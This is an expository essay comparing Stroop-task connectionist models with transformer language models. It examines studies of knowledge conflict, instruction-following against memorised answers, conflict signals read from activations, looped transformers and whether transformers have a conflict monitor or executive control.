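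$$c(i,b_1,b_2) = \phi(i,b_1)\,\phi(i,b_2)\,\bigl(1 - |\phi(i,b_1)-\phi(i,b_2)|\bigr)$$

and the score for a whole response is the average over its positions.

If both answers score 0.6, the conflict is 0.36. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same product, but the last factor halves the conflict to 0.18. The product has the same form as the Hopfield energy of two units that inhibit each other, and the last factor gives extra weight to how equal the scores are. As in the feedforward model that Blais and colleagues used, the researchers decide which answers are incompatible.

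They gave Llama-3.3-70B 300 questions with false statements, under two different instructions. One told the model to trust its own knowledge in case of conflict, and the other to treat the user's statement as authoritative. They then compared the third of responses with the lowest conflict scores with the third that had the highest. The table gives the percentage of responses that ended with the false answer:

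| Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user | 39 | 53 |
| Trust own knowledge | 11 | 7 |

The instruction therefore made more difference when conflict was high. This interaction was statistically reliable (p = 0.039) and stronger among the 147 questions that fell into the same third under both instructions (p = 0.003). The decrease from 11 to 7 per cent is only about four responses, so it is weak evidence on its own. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Its rate rose from 28 to 41 per cent under the first instruction and fell from 35 to 30 per cent under the second. The researchers couldn't test Gemma-3-27B this way because it always gave the false answer when told to follow the user.

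Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that the models may detect conflict and rely more on the instruction when they do. But a high score may just identify difficult questions, where the two answers have similar support. An instruction of constant strength will change more answers on those questions even if nothing in the model detects conflict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each instruction shifts the gap between the two answers' logits by 2 in the direction it favours. In the high-conflict group, the answers start level, so the false answer has a probability of 88 per cent under the instruction that favours it and 12 per cent under the other. In the low-conflict group, the false answer starts 5 ahead on half of the questions and 5 behind on the rest, so its average probability is 52 per cent under the first instruction and 48 per cent under the second. Instruction-following therefore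 rises with the conflict score, even though the instructions are equally strong in both groups and the model contains no conflict monitor.

### Raising the conflict score

The correlation doesn't show that conflict drives behaviour, so the researchers also tried to raise conflict directly. They chose questions the model had originally answered from memory. For each one, they found the point in the model's reasoning where both answers were most strongly encoded together. They then added the vectors for both answers to the model's activations throughout the reasoning, keeping the written text the same.

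The model switched to the false answer in 10.3 per cent of responses when the instruction favoured that answer, but in only 1.4 per cent when the instruction opposed it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that steering alone can't explain the difference, because the intervention was the same in both cases. They interpret the difference as a sign that the model uses conflict to regulate how closely it follows the instruction.

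The difference could also come from how large a lead the remembered answer starts with. That lead may be large when the instruction supports the answer and small when it opposes it, and the same disturbance will reverse a small lead more often than a large one. The selection of questions complicates this explanation, because a model that answers from memory against its instructions may have an especially strong memory, which would make the lead larger. The researchers don't report matching the starting leads, so the experiment doesn't rule this explanation out.

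They also don't report a random-noise control for this experiment. In an earlier experiment on Llama, with different settings, noise alone changed 4.6 per cent of answers. A disturbance unrelated to either answer might therefore account for some of the 10.3 per cent, especially on close questions.

A more basic problem is that the intervention strengthens the encoded answers. In the 2001 Stroop network, this would be like exciting both response units, which raises conflict but can also change which response the network gives. A test of the monitor would change the monitoring unit's activity and leave the response units alone.

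Another experiment in the same work is closer to monitoring in one respect. The researchers showed models 30 questions, each labelled with a number for how strongly the model had encoded one of the answers, and asked them to label new questions. With three possible labels, Gemma and Llama were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Each model also predicted its own labels better than the other model's. Injecting the false answer shifted the predicted labels in the expected direction by 0.52 on average, while injecting an unrelated concept shifted them by 0.09.

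This is reasonable evidence that the models' reports depend on their internal states. But the task concerns the strength of one answer, not conflict between two. The researchers also acknowledge that ordinary processing could read the label from the injected content, without a separate process to monitor it.

### Conflict signals that researchers can read

Several studies have found that a simple classifier can identify conflict from a model's activations. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically labelled passages of reasoning in which an image, a text and remembered knowledge disagreed. Linear classifiers distinguished the types of conflict from one another and from passages without conflict. They ranked a passage of the right type above one of another type 93 to 99 per cent of the time, and worked best on activations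 from the middle to late layers. Classifying single words or word pieces was harder. In the paper's example, the classifier missed 47 per cent of those inside conflicting passages.

Tang and colleagues also used the classifier to make a model less likely to choose continuations that would lead to conflict. In one model, the rate of detected conflict between image and text fell from 0.10 to 0.02. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a classifier detects conflict from one set of attention heads and triggers the ablation of another set. In both cases the researchers added the monitor and controller, so the results don't show that the model has its own.

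In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B incompatible instructions, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. In about 26 per cent of these prompts, the two instructions pushed the logit of the first output token in opposite directions. Zeng counts these as cases where the model detected the conflict, but the opposed contributions are evidence of the conflict itself, not of a part of the network that detects it.

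A separate conflict signal is hard to find because the activations that distinguish conflict from no conflict also carry information about the answers. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* reports a conflict signal that can be decoded from the middle layers of LLaVA-OV-7B. It also reports attention patterns suggesting that detecting conflict is distinct from resolving it, but presents separating the two as an open challenge.

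A difference in activations between prompts with and without conflict may reflect which answer the model gives, as Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They compared average activations for a question alone and for the same question after a passage containing a false answer, and used the difference as a direction in the model's activations. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations along it towards the question-only state raised the share of remembered answers from 34 to 57 per cent on one set of questions. Moving them the other way raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 49 to 56 per cent. The direction separates conflict from no conflict, but changing it also alters which answer the model gives. This is to be expected, because Lou and colleagues used only questions on which the false passage had changed the model's answer, so the two conditions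 differed in the answer as well as in conflict.

### How to test for a monitor

A decisive experiment would change only the conflict signal, hold the competing answers fixed, and test whether later control changes. In a Stroop task, a researcher could choose a candidate signal that rises with conflict across different words and colours. After the model had processed an incongruent word, the researcher would raise or lower that signal and check that the encoding and the logits of both colour names stayed the same. To test later control, the researcher would show a second incongruent word, with new colours, only after the model had answered the first.

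If the signal belongs to a monitor that strengthens control, raising it should reduce interference from the second word, and lowering it should increase that interference. Raising it should also reduce any benefit from a congruent second word, which would help distinguish stronger colour naming from a general improvement. Changing an unrelated signal by the same amount should have much less effect. A further condition could increase competition between the answers while holding the signal at its previous level. If the adjustment depends on the monitor, the extra competition should not change the second word's effect.

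A test for an internal conflict monitor would have to keep the text of the model's first answer the same throughout, because the model may be reacting to that text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports 146 episodes in which a model went off topic and then corrected itself. Features linked to self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in comparison episodes, and they began to change before the correction appeared, as one might expect from an internal monitor. But the visible off-topic text was enough by itself to make the model start again, so an internal monitor isn't needed to explain the correction.

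No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run this test for conflict. The nearest experiments concern confidence and errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. A direction in the model's activations distinguished high from low confidence. Steering from the low-confidence end to the high-confidence end reduced abstention from 66.5 to 7.0 per cent.

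This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether the model answers. However, the researchers defined confidence as the best answer's margin over the option to abstain, so steering also changed the support for the responses. They estimated that 67 per cent of the effect came from shifting probability between abstaining and answering, and 26 per cent from a change in how the model used a given level of confidence. A test for a monitor would have to eliminate the first contribution.

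Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) separated the signal from the answer more successfully in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to factual questions and asked whether each was correct. Corrupting the activations for the answer almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring one layer's original activation at the line break just after the answer recovered about 74 per cent of that ability.

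A classifier could also predict the model's judgement from activations at some later positions, but restoring those activations had no effect. A signal that researchers can read may therefore play no part in the behaviour it predicts. Ablating only the activation at the line break did no harm, apparently because the last part of the answer carries much of the same information. A search for a conflict monitor could run into the same problem, since removing one copy of a signal might change nothing while another remains.

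The signal at the line break behaves somewhat like an error monitor, and detecting an error is closely linked to whether the model then changes its answer. When Gemma judged one of its wrong answers to be wrong, it changed the answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when it judged the wrong answer correct. But Gemma was revising the same answer after being asked to check it. Conflict adaptation would require the signal to change how the model handles a new stimulus, including after a correct answer.

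## What carries over to transformers and what does not

There is no good evidence yet that transformers contain a conflict monitor, but interference does not require one. The 1990 Stroop network has no monitor, and words still interfere with its colour naming. A transformer can share some parts of the Stroop models without sharing them all, so each part has to be compared separately.

| Part of the Stroop models | Nearest counterpart in a transformer | Match |
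|---|---|---|
| Separate colour and word pathways | Groups of components that support different tokens | Partial: the groups overlap and can change with the prompt |
| Strength from training | Weights shaped by how often a continuation appeared in training | Good in principle, but the evidence is mostly correlational |
| Task demand units | Instruction tokens, or a direction in the activations that selects a source | Partial: instruction tokens also carry content |
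| Settling over time | Successive layers, or repeated passes in looped models | Loose |
| Mutual inhibition between responses | None within one ordinary pass | Missing |
| Conflict monitor | Conflict signals that researchers can read | Unproven |
| Feedback from monitor to control | Adjustment after an incongruent word, with an unknown cause | Unproven |

Overlap between groups of components doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison with pathways. Cohen and colleagues gave each colour and each word its own unit to keep their network easy to interpret, and they report that preliminary simulations with items spread over many units led to the same findings. A habit that depends on dozens of attention heads could therefore still act like a pathway. Some heads favour the remembered answer in one kind of prompt and the prompt's answer in another, which is a bigger problem because no unit in the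 1990 network switches in this way.

A pathway's strength depends on the consistency of practice as well as its frequency. In Cohen and colleagues' model, more consistent practice produces stronger connections. They point out that a string of letters nearly always goes with the same word, whereas the colour red goes with heat, embarrassment and stopping as well as with its name. "Absence makes the heart grow" is an extreme case of consistency, since it nearly always continues in the same way. How often a phrase or a country appears in the training text may therefore be a poor guide to how strong a language model's habit is.

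### Does conflict need recurrence?

In the 2001 model, conflicting responses suppress each other, which requires a loop. An ordinary transformer has no such loop while it computes one token. A head in layer 10 can oppose a word that heads in layer 9 promoted, but it can't affect layer 9 during the same pass.

So a single pass can't contain response conflict in the 2001 sense, but it can contain interference, as the feedforward network of 1990 does. Botvinick and colleagues say that the recurrent Stroop network suited their way of measuring conflict. That is a reason to use it in their simulations, but it doesn't show that competition requires recurrence.

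Their broader definition requires only that incompatible representations be active together. In a language model, the step that picks the next token could make candidates such as "fonder" and "heavy" incompatible, since it can choose only one. This constraint is part of the system rather than just a label an experimenter applies. But it makes every pair of tokens incompatible, including "big" and "large", so it would count much harmless uncertainty as conflict.

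Recurrence also lets a written word disturb the task units in the 2001 network. In a typical language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If the instruction comes first, the stimulus cannot change the vectors already computed for the instruction, but it can still reduce how much later positions attend to them.

If the instruction comes after the stimulus, the instruction's vectors can depend on the stimulus. Reversing their order could therefore help show whether the stimulus weakens an instruction by changing its representation or by drawing attention away from it. The reversal would also change which of the two is closer to the answer, so the experiment would need neutral stimuli in both orders.

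### Layers and loops as a substitute for time

Interference mainly slows people down, but an ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for every token. Layers may be a rough substitute for time, because the leading answer can change from one layer to the next. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) examined questions with a tempting wrong answer (for example, Chicago as the capital of Illinois). The models showed signs of favouring the tempting answer in earlier layers and the correct one in later layers. Measures of this change helped predict how much difficulty people had, beyond what the final layer or a single intermediate layer could predict.

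When a tempting answer leads in a transformer's early layers and then loses to the correct one, it resembles a habitual response that leads early and then loses in a Stroop model. But a recurrent network applies the same connections repeatedly, while each transformer layer has its own weights. The correct answer might therefore come late because the layers that retrieve it are late, rather than because it competes with the tempting answer. Ablating the components that support the tempting answer would help distinguish these explanations. If competition causes the delay, the correct answer should then take the lead in an earlier layer.

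Some recent language models do have loops within the computation of one token. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design in which one group of layers reads the input, a second runs several times, and a third produces the prediction. The second group starts from random numbers. On each repetition it receives its own previous output and the original input, so activity from its last layer can reach its first.

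*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that looped models often reach a fixed point, a state that another repetition of the loop leaves unchanged. Each layer in the loop then has its own stable state, and the attention patterns stabilise too. *Solve the Loop* (2026) treats a limited number of repetitions as an approximation to the fixed point, with an error that shrinks geometrically. For example, if each repetition halves the remaining distance, ten repetitions leave about a thousandth of it. This result depends on an assumption that may not hold for every trained model.

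Tokens in the same text can need different numbers of repetitions. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.14, between a token's position and the number of repetitions it needed in the looped model Huginn. This number is a better candidate for a counterpart to response time than anything in an ordinary transformer. If interference works in a looped model as it does in people, the model should need more repetitions to settle on the ink colour of an incongruent word than on that of a row of Xs.

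However, a network can settle without mutual inhibition. The units of the 1990 network settle even though its two outputs never affect each other. To test for response conflict in a looped model, a researcher could strengthen one answer during one repetition and check whether the other weakens in the next, then repeat the test with the answers swapped. It is also unclear how much the repetitions resemble reasoning. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) calls the evidence for a hidden chain of thought in these models mixed, and notes that some of them repeat stages resembling those of a feedforward pass.

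### The loop through written text

An ordinary transformer has a loop through the text it generates, because each new token becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. Later passes can also use intermediate vectors from earlier positions, but each layer can use only those produced by the layer below it. The top layer's output can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a generated token.

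A token carries little information about the competition that produced it. The word "fonder" is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Stored vectors may preserve some of the difference, but only higher layers can read it. Written reasoning can carry more. If the model writes that the saying ends in "fonder" but the instruction requires "heavy", later passes can compare both words with the instruction.

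This loop doesn't reliably improve control. When a model reads its own text, it can correct an early mistake or build on it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, 2026) suggests that reasoning models often don't fully overcome language models' difficulty inhibiting automatic responses, although they may in future. Longer reasoning had mixed effects on Memo Trap, and in the rabbit puzzle the habit overrode the instruction during the written reasoning.

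### Do transformers lack executive control?

Patel and colleagues raise a different objection, about control rather than recurrence. In their published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they write that transformers "lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention" and conclude that these models fail to increase control as interference rises.

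Patel explains the first claim in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. The missing mechanism would set priorities according to the goal from the outset, and would inhibit a habitual response rather than only reduce its weight. In Patel's terms, transformers can impose a soft constraint on reading but not a hard one.

The evidence comes from long lists of coloured words. Dolan reports that GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the ink colours correctly in incongruent lists of five words, but only 1 per cent in lists of 20 or 40. The figure in PNAS Nexus for 40 words is 15 per cent, still a large drop. According to Patel, accuracy was nearly perfect when rows of Xs replaced the words, so trouble seeing the colours or keeping track of the list can't easily explain the result. If the 1 per cent figure is right, accuracy was also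 far below what guessing among a handful of colours would give. The model had probably switched to reading the words.

This is good evidence that control failed on long lists, but it doesn't show that the model had none. Without any control, GPT-4o would probably have read the words in short lists too, but it nearly always named the colours there. The 1990 network would behave in much the same way if its colour-naming unit became less active as a list grew longer. The results are therefore consistent with an instruction that loses influence as competing words accumulate. In tests published in PNAS Nexus, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, but developers have replaced those models too.

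The 1990 model also doesn't require a separate mechanism for attention. Cohen and colleagues write that attention need not be a unique or even distinct component, and that it can be an additional input that supports processing in one pathway. They suspect that attention both excites relevant units and inhibits irrelevant ones, but their network only does the first, so the word still affects colour naming.

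The standard model of the Stroop effect also imposes a soft constraint. This lets it reproduce human performance, because a constraint that excluded the word completely would eliminate the interference that people show. A lack of hard constraints therefore can't by itself distinguish transformers from people. Patel and colleagues observed a difference in how well control holds up over a long list.

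A transformer can also learn a form of control that nobody built into it. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, trained small transformers on a working-memory task. The models had two layers with two attention heads each, and no feedforward networks. Each symbol came with a register (a labelled place in memory) and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The model had to output whether the symbol matched the one last stored in that register, then follow the instruction.

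Suppose register 0 holds symbol 5 and the next entry is "ignore, register 0, symbol 1". The model should answer "different" and keep symbol 5 in the register. An attention head finds information by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. After training, the queries selected the right register and the keys included the store or ignore instruction. Entries marked "ignore" received only about 0.4 per cent of the attention in one layer. The researchers could make the model treat a stored symbol as ignored by patching in keys from a sequence with the opposite instruction.

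The models learned to keep symbols and registers separate only when the task required it. If each register had its own set of symbols, a model could succeed without this separation, and the same mechanism didn't develop. When it did develop, it helped the model with new kinds of input. The experiment shows that a transformer doesn't need a built-in control module. However, a tiny model trained on one task is weak evidence about large language models, and this one has no strong habitual response for the instruction to override.

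Patel accepts that more training could make language models reliable on longer lists, but regards this as control of one task, learned through exposure. On this view, people have a more general ability that doesn't depend on heavy training. This claim is easier to test than the one about architecture, because researchers could train a model to resist one kind of habit and see whether it gets better at resisting an unrelated kind.

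The 1990 network wouldn't pass such a test, because its designers gave it one task demand unit for each task and no way to set up a new one. It is also unsettled whether people have a single control module, so lacking one may not distinguish transformers from people. *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (2025) describes a theory that predicts different degrees of control across brain regions.

Patel also argues that written reasoning and computer code avoid the Stroop task, as people do when they blur their vision to avoid reading the word. This is fair for code, since a program that measures pixel colours has no reading response to suppress. But written reasoning is the only way an ordinary transformer can return a result from its top layer to its bottom one, so a critic who faults transformers for lacking feedback should count it as feedback.

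Patel and colleagues are more convincing when they claim that transformers don't increase control as interference rises. Doing so would require something like the loop from monitor to controller in the 2001 model, and nobody has clearly shown such a loop in a transformer. Without one, a transformer couldn't adjust its control, but instructions could still control processing and competing responses could still interfere.

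### Instructions that carry their own content

*A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) notes that vision models trained with methods such as DINO generally lack explicit top-down control. A model that receives only an image has no separate statement of a goal, whereas a language model receives one in its instruction. The instruction resembles a task demand unit because it changes how the network processes other inputs.

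Instructions in a transformer work somewhat differently from task demand units. A task demand unit adds to the input of other units, whereas an instruction can change attention weights, which multiply the information that heads copy. The cue-controlled networks of Zhang and colleagues also process task cues in a dedicated stream, while a transformer applies the same parameters to instruction tokens as to any others. It must learn in training which parts of the text to treat as instructions.

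Cohen and colleagues call the effect of a task demand unit "strictly modulatory" because the unit carries no information about the right answer. An instruction in words usually can't be so neutral. "Do not mention a white bear" has to name the bear, which introduces the concept the model is supposed to avoid.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) investigated prompts of this kind in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. The title refers to a finding that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. A typical prompt asks the model to describe an arctic environment. Different versions tell it to include a white bear, not to mention one, or not to mention flowers, and a baseline version adds no instruction. The full set covers 17 concepts and 136 contexts.

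In Llama-3.1-8B, telling the model to avoid a concept, rather than include it, slightly lowered average attention to the words for that concept but raised it in some heads. The ten heads with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15, and head 4 in layer 14 gave those words an extra 6.8 percentage points of its attention.

The prompts' wording may explain some of this increase. The example ban, "Do not mention white bear", ends with the concept, but "Include white bear in the description" continues for three more words. A head that favours recent words would attend more to the concept in the first prompt, whether or not the prompt forbids it. Changing the second prompt to "In the description, include white bear" would remove this difference. For comparison, the study also tests these heads with a ban on an unrelated concept, but in only seven cases.

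The generated texts don't clearly show that the forbidden concept leaked into them. On average, banning the concept made the texts about 0.012 closer to it in meaning than the baseline texts, while banning an unrelated concept made them about 0.024 closer. Telling the model to include the concept made them 0.120 closer. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded texts that broke the ban by naming the concept, which complicates the comparison. About 8 per cent of texts appear to be missing for this reason, compared with 10 per cent in the baseline, so the ban may have had little effect on whether the model named the concept.

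Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim to have found the full human effect. Classifiers detected the concept most strongly overall when the prompt told the model to include it, less strongly when it banned the concept, and least when it didn't mention it. Even so, the study illustrates a difference from the Stroop models, whose task demand units can't direct attention to a forbidden word because they don't contain any words.

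An instruction to ignore the word also has to mention it, which complicates tests of habit against instruction. Researchers could separate the effect of the mention from that of the instruction by comparing instructions that use the same words in reversed roles, such as "report the ink and ignore the word" and "report the word and ignore the ink".

### Why output probabilities can't measure conflict

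The 2001 model measures conflict by multiplying the activations of competing responses. A language model's output probabilities can't fully replace these activations because they contain only relative information. The table compares two pairs of candidates with different logits. The last two columns treat the logits as the net inputs of response units in a Stroop network.

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Logistic activations | Product of activations |
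|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.998 and 0.993 | 0.99 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.50 | 0.37 |

The softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities because the gap between the logits is 1 in each case. The product of the activations, which corresponds to the Hopfield energy in the 2001 model, is much higher for the first pair. Any measure calculated only from the probabilities, such as entropy, the probability of the strongest answer or the product of the two probabilities, is the same for both pairs.

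A full vocabulary makes a small difference. Suppose the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 100 in both cases. The pair with logits of 6 and 5 then has 85 per cent of the total probability, while the pair with 1 and 0 has less than 4 per cent. But the other tokens affect only each pair's total share, and the first candidate in each pair is still about 2.7 times as probable as the second. If the other tokens' logits also rose by 5, the pair with 6 and 5 would have the same small share as the pair with 1 and 0.

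Multiplying activations computed from the logits wouldn't solve the problem. Only differences between logits affect the model's output, so a logit of zero has no special meaning, whereas zero activation in a Stroop network means the unit is inactive. The values 0.99 and 0.37 show what the probabilities leave out, but they don't measure conflict in a transformer.

Botvinick and colleagues describe another measure of conflict, from work by Schneider and Detweiler, for networks that represent each item as a pattern across many units. Each module adds the vectors of the signals it receives, and a short total indicates that the signals conflict. This measure might carry over to transformers because the residual stream also adds vectors, but it could miss conflict between signals that support incompatible tokens without pointing in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (−2, 0)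 add up to a vector of length 1, while (3, 0) and (0, 2) add up to one of length 3.6. A short total could also mean that both signals were weak.

It would be better to measure how far each source moves the gap between two logits, as Yu and colleagues did for attention heads, since an equal shift in all the logits doesn't affect the gap. In the Memo Trap example, a push of 3 towards "fonder" and one of 2 towards "heavy" leave the same final gap as an unopposed push of 1 towards "fonder", so researchers have to measure the sources separately.

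### Is an override a literal conflict?

The argument that one response can literally override another in a transformer starts from the working definition, which requires two active sources of support for incompatible outputs, each of which can be changed separately. Experiments with false statements and redefined words come close to showing this in transformers, and the 1990 network meets the definition without recurrence, mutual inhibition or a monitor. On this view, if a model ends the quotation with "fonder" while the instruction still supports "heavy", the habit has literally overridden the instruction. If it gives "forest" despite active support for "hospital", the instruction has overridden the habit. Defenders of this view deny that competing responses must suppress each other or that the network must detect their competition.

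Someone can accept the definition but reject the claim that transformers have been shown to meet it. Heads share functions and compensate for one another, and the best experiments change positions in the prompt rather than cleanly separated mechanisms. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives another reason for caution. A head can be necessary for a behaviour, contain information that a classifier can read, and restore the behaviour when researchers repair it within the same prompt, but its activation may not have the same effect in a different prompt.

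Quirke's results weaken the comparison with pathways more than they weaken the claim of conflict. The word pathway in the 1990 network carries words on every trial, so a head that plays a role in only one prompt is not much like it. The working definition of conflict only requires the sources to be distinct during one episode. Quirke also notes that untested components or settings could contain a selection signal that does transfer.

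A critic can instead accept all the experiments but reject the definition as too weak, since even a pair of kitchen scales meets it. The critic would say "conflict" should apply only when the competing responses affect each other, as they do in the 2001 model. An ordinary transformer could then have interference within a single pass, but not response conflict. This position is consistent, but the same would then be true of the 1990 network.

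The control objection is that the instruction may not control processing, but simply add more text with its own associations. If so, the comparison with task demand units would be weaker, but two learned habits, completing a saying and doing what a request says, could still conflict by supporting incompatible tokens.

Even on the weaker definition, a wrong answer doesn't establish an override, because the losing source must also have been active. A model might write "fonder" because it never processed the instruction, in which case nothing competed with the habit. Ablating the instruction components can help distinguish the two cases, because it should make "fonder" more probable only if those components were supporting "heavy".
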